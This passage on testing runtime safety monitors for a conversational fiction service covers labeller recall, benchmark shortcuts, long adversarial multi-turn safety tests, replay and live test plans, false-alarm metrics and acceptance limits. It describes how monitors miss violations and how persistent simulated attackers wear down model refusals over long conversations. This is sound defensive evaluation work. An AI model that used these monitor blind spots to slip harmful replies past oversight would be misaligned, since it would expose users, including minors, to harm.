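Li and colleagues tested their program as well as proving theorems about it. They generated 5,000 random traces of one to eight turns from SpecGuard's 15 propositions. The monitor raised an alarm on 995 of these traces and produced 1,652 witnesses, because one trace can match several rules. Every witness passed a checker that re-evaluated the rule, confirmed that the trace was unchanged and compared every proposition with its recorded source.

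Another check compared SpecGuard's scores with its decisions on the 10,075 benchmark dialogues. The score measures how much of a forbidden pattern a dialogue completes, and it should equal 1 exactly when the monitor reports a violation. The team found no mismatches. They also inserted labels that state a verdict, such as "the response is unsafe", into the random traces. SpecGuard removed them all and its decisions stayed the same, so another classifier's verdict can't enter the trace this way.

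These tests are useful for checking the program, but they can't reveal labelling errors. A random trace doesn't come from a conversation, so its labels can't be wrong. The score and the verdict come from the same trace, so they would agree even if the labeller had missed every refusal in the 10,075 dialogues. Replaying witnesses also can't reveal missed violations, because they leave no witness.

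### Measuring the labeller

To measure labelling errors, people have to label real conversations without seeing the labeller's answers. Two people should label part of the sample independently. If they often disagree about whether "enough" counts as a stop, the proposition needs a clearer definition before anyone can measure the labeller's accuracy on it.

Measuring the labeller's recall on a rare proposition requires a large sample. If it finds 270 of 300 real stops, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. But if users say stop once in 200 turns, someone would have to read about 60,000 turns to find 300 stops. Reading only the turns that the labeller flagged would be much faster but would reveal none of its misses. A better shortcut is to read the turns that match a broad list of words that might signal a stop, plus a random sample of the remaining turns to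 estimate how many stops the word list missed.

The limit on false disclosures under R2, one in 50,000 turns, is even harder to confirm. The operator would need about 150,000 turns from adults without an error to confirm it with 95% confidence. It is easier to measure how many whole sessions end with a wrong latch.

### Testing the meaning of a formula

Short example traces can show that a formula has the wrong meaning, but only if they include the right cases. A tester can check the examples by introducing small mistakes into the formula, such as replacing "since" with "once" or removing a "not", and seeing whether the formula then gives a different answer on at least one example.

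The earlier correction to R1 shows why this matters. The original and corrected formulas give the same results on the three example traces used to compare translations of R1, because none has an opt-in and a stop at the same turn. They differ on the one-turn trace {opt-in, stop, scene}, where the original permits the scene and the correction forbids it, so adding this trace to the tests distinguishes them.

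Examples cannot replace human review, because the person who writes them may overlook the same cases that the formula fails to cover. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a formula reflects choices about what to monitor and whose interests to prioritise. At least one of the people who check sessions against the original policy should therefore not have seen the formulas. For R1, that reviewer should ideally be an experienced role-player, who will know ways of leaving a scene that an engineer wouldn't think of.

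### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

A benchmark can give a monitor a high score for the wrong reason. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations. All 750 positive conversations have three user turns and all 1,050 negative ones have one, so counting the turns separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. GPT-4o mini, which read the full transcripts, scored only 0.659.

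CoSafe's negative sessions are also a poor sample of harmless use, since many are direct attacks in a single message. Mishra and colleagues used CoSafe to choose a threshold for their weighted sum, and at that threshold it flagged all 120 ordinary chats they tested.

Every session in CRA-Bench has eight turns, so a monitor cannot use length as a shortcut, but the benchmark also cannot show what happens in longer conversations. CRA-Net had learned to recognise the repetitive wording of the benchmark's first version, whose 9,600 user messages included only 1,197 different texts, one of which appeared 200 times. Paraphrasing raised the number of different texts to 3,359, and the most frequent one then appeared 36 times.

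SafeMTData has a different problem, because it counts refused attacks as positive. For a rule that forbids harmful help, an alarm on a fully refused attack is a false alarm, but the benchmark counts it as correct. SpecGuard flagged 90.7% of the attacks, although its rules are all broken only when the model gives substantive help. Either the model gave some help in most attacks, or the labeller reported help that was not there. The benchmark's labels are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

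Before using any benchmark, an operator should try a few detectors that ought to fail, such as ones that count turns, count words or read only the opening message. If any of them scores well, a high score for the monitor means little.

### Safety tests of long conversations

Most multi-turn safety benchmarks use short conversations. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions in 1,300 scenarios, with conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Another model played a user who tried to provoke a specific harm, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. The seven-turn rates ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

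A longer conversation has more chances to go wrong, so the increase does not prove that later replies are riskier. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply. Knowing when the first unsafe reply occurs is more useful for testing a monitor, because a three-turn test would have missed the 43.6% of unsafe seven-turn conversations that first became unsafe after turn 3.

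Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran a much longer test in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. Their conversations ran to 101 messages after the opening prompt, including 51 replies from the model under test. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. Across three open-weight models and two requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the end.

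This is good evidence that a short test can miss later failures, but it covers only a narrow range of conversations. Each combination of model and request had 2,500 conversations, all starting from the same prompt. Llama Guard was the only judge, and the team had not yet checked its labels against human reviewers. The tests included no harmless sessions, so they cannot show how often a monitor would raise false alarms.

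Salmani and Lewis also tested branching in shorter conversations. They generated two continuations at every message until depth 11, which gives 2,048 paths through each tree. An operator could run a monitor over trees like these to check that it restores the right state on each branch. But the trees would need to contain stops and disclosures, because persistent harmful requests do not test R1 or R2.

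Canaverde and colleagues' 50-turn test of style constraints covers instruction following, not safety. None of these tests measures how well a monitor performs over 500 turns of fiction, so an operator has to build one that does.

### A test plan for the four rules

A replay test runs the monitor on fixed transcripts, and a live test runs the whole service. A good model may break R2 so rarely that a live test would contain no violations to detect, so the tester should write violating replies and insert them into recorded sessions. A live test is still needed to show what happens after the service withholds a reply, because the conversation from then on would differ from the transcript.

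The replay test should use matched pairs of sessions, like the two hotel sessions. The sessions in each pair have the same story, length and final reply, but only one contains the stop, so a detector can't tell them apart by counting turns or recognising the genre. Liao and colleagues train their guard model on a related kind of pair, made by cutting an unsafe conversation just before and just after the first offending reply. A monitor should flag only the longer version.

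The pairs should cover easy cases first, then cases that look similar but need the opposite verdict:

| Rule | The monitor should raise an alarm | The monitor should not raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the user says dinner is ready and the reply continues the scene | a character shouts "Stop!" and the scene continues |
| R2 | the user discloses being a minor, deletes the message and gets a romantic reply | Tom says he is fifteen, and two adult characters later kiss |
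| R3 | two branches each reveal two different details about Anna | the model gives Anna's home town four times |
| R4 | the reminder comes one minute late | the narrator skips three weeks in ten minutes of real time |

The tester then varies the conditions around these cases:

| What to vary | Values | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 10, 100 and 500 turns | false alarms that accumulate |
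| Distance from trigger to violation | 1, 9, 90 and 450 turns, where they fit | lost state |
| Wording | ten paraphrases of each trigger | patterns that match only familiar phrases |
| Language | every supported language, and messages that mix two | missed stops and disclosures |
| Summarisation | off, and on with the trigger in the summarised part | a user fact that disappears or becomes a story fact |
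| Branching | none, then an edit, a regeneration and a fork | a stop that no longer applies on another branch |

Testing every combination of conditions would take too many sessions. The tester can change one condition at a time, then add combinations likely to cause trouble, such as a long distance combined with summarisation.

The distance between related events is worth testing separately because the results can help locate a fault. When Alamdari and colleagues tested language-model judges on events 1 to 1,000 steps apart, smaller models began to make more mistakes at a distance of about ten. A monitor that stores the earlier event as a bit should not become less accurate with distance. If it detects R2 violations five turns after a disclosure but not 450 turns after it, the likely causes are lost state or a labeller that needs context it doesn't have.

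People who did not write the labeller's patterns or prompts should write the paraphrases. If the labeller learns from examples, all versions of a sentence must go in the same set, either training or test. Translations need a fluent speaker, because a literal translation of "I'm done" may not be something anyone would type.

The live test needs simulated users, who can either send a fixed series of messages or adapt their probing to the model's replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and Jiang, 2026) used both methods to test models in long mental-health conversations. A fixed script makes it easier to compare two versions of the service, while an adaptive user can follow up on a weak refusal. Some simulated users should be harmless and talkative, because false alarms affect ordinary sessions.

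### Measuring the results

The **session false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm, and the operator should report it separately for each session length. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in 1,000 independent harmless sessions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A test of this size with no false alarms therefore bounds the rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which could still mean false alarms in 300 sessions a day for a service with 100,000 daily sessions. The bound applies only to sessions like those in the test, so testing 1,000 ten-turn chats gives little evidence about the rate for 500-turn stories.

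Users leave at different times, which makes the simple share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm misleading. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on the safety of models that process images and text, uses a Kaplan–Meier estimate for a similar problem. This method multiplies the chances of getting through each period without a failure, counting only the conversations still running. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless sessions raise an alarm by turn 50, then 500 users leave, and 10 of the remaining 490 sessions raise one by turn 100. The simple share is 2%, but the estimated rate for a 100-turn session is 1 − (990/1,000 × 480/490), or about 3%. The estimate assumes that users who leave early would have had the same false-alarm rate as those who stay.

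Every published rate should come with the threshold and the number of sessions. Mishra and colleagues report the false-alarm rate of CRA-Net DA on 1,000 ordinary chats as 0% in the text and 60% in a table, both with the same threshold from the first version of CRA-Bench. A reader can't tell which is correct without repeating the test.

**Recall** is the share of violating sessions in which the monitor detects the violation. An alarm at turn 20 should not count as detecting a violation at turn 80 in the same session. The operator should also report recall for each rule, since a perfect result on R4 could hide a poor one on R2.

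**Turns to detection** for R1 to R3 is the turn of the alarm minus the turn of the violation. A monitor that withholds replies needs a value of zero, because if the alarm comes any later, the user has already seen the reply. Missed violations have no detection turn, so the average should appear next to recall. Studies define this measure differently. Mishra and colleagues count the turns left in the session when the alarm comes, so their figure of 1.83 for CRA-Net does not mean that it detected attacks within two turns.

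**Added delay.** Users notice the slowest replies more than the average one, so the operator should report the median and 99th percentile of the delay the monitor adds, measured at turn 500 as well as turn 10. Averages from batch tests can understate the delay of a single turn. For example, SpecGuard's 13.8 milliseconds per turn is the total running time divided by the number of turns, with four processes working in parallel. If all four were equally busy, a single turn took about 55 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for chat.

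### Acceptance criteria

The operator should set limits before the test, based on how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary question under R1 is a small interruption, while a missed disclosure under R2 could expose a minor to romantic content. One reasonable set of limits for 500-turn sessions is:

| Rule | Highest false-alarm rate | Alarms allowed in 1,000 harmless sessions | Highest miss rate | Misses allowed in 300 violating sessions |
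|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5% | 38 | 5% | 8 |
| R2 | 1% | 4 | 1% | 0 |
| R3 | 1% | 4 | 5% | 8 |

For R2, a wrongly restricted adult should count as a false alarm even if the model never attempts a romantic reply. The allowed numbers are lower than the percentages suggest so that passing the test gives 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. Four alarms in 1,000 sessions is a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 1%. R4 needs no allowance for labelling errors if the service sends the reminders itself, so it should pass every clock test. The exhaustive tests of R1 to R3 should also have no failures.

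R2's limits may be too strict for any labeller that works from text alone. If so, the operator should not loosen them to pass the test. The service could instead require an age check before any romantic content, so that it no longer depends on users disclosing their age.

The limits should hold separately in every supported language. A pooled test with few Spanish sessions could pass even if the labeller missed every stop in them. Each retest after a failure also needs fresh sessions, because an operator who keeps adjusting the labeller and repeating the same test will eventually fit it to those sessions.

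### After a change

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends keeping temporal rules in place throughout an agent's life and using them as regression tests when its model or code changes. In its example, three agents handle greetings, weather questions and farewells. Ten runs with a strong model in all three agents produced no violations. When a smaller model replaced it in two of them, some runs broke the rules about the order of tool calls. The test detected the effect of the change, although ten clean runs are weak evidence by themselves, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

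The fiction service can use its test sessions in the same way:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Language model | labelling accuracy on its replies, and the live test |
| Labeller | labelling accuracy, thresholds, and all replay and live tests |
| Rule | the exhaustive test, the example traces and the review against the policy |
| Summaries or context limit | long distances between trigger and violation |
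| Editing or forking features | the branching tests |

A new language model can affect the monitor even if the labeller hasn't changed. If the old model began every out-of-story reply with "Stepping out of the story" and the new one doesn't, a text pattern for that phrase will stop working.

To investigate such problems later, the service should log each turn's labels and supporting words, the monitor's state before and after, the parent turn, the verdict, the service's response and the added delay. Each entry should also include the versions of the model, labeller and rule. SpecGuard's witnesses include a fingerprint of the rule and a digest of the trace, both short codes computed from the contents. If someone later edits the rule or the trace, its code no longer matches and the witness fails its replay.

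Before switching to a new labeller, the operator can run it alongside the old one for a week without letting it affect any replies. People then read the turns on which the two disagree, plus a random sample of the rest in case both made the same mistake. Reading a smaller sample every month is worthwhile even when the software stays the same, because users will phrase requests to stop in new ways.
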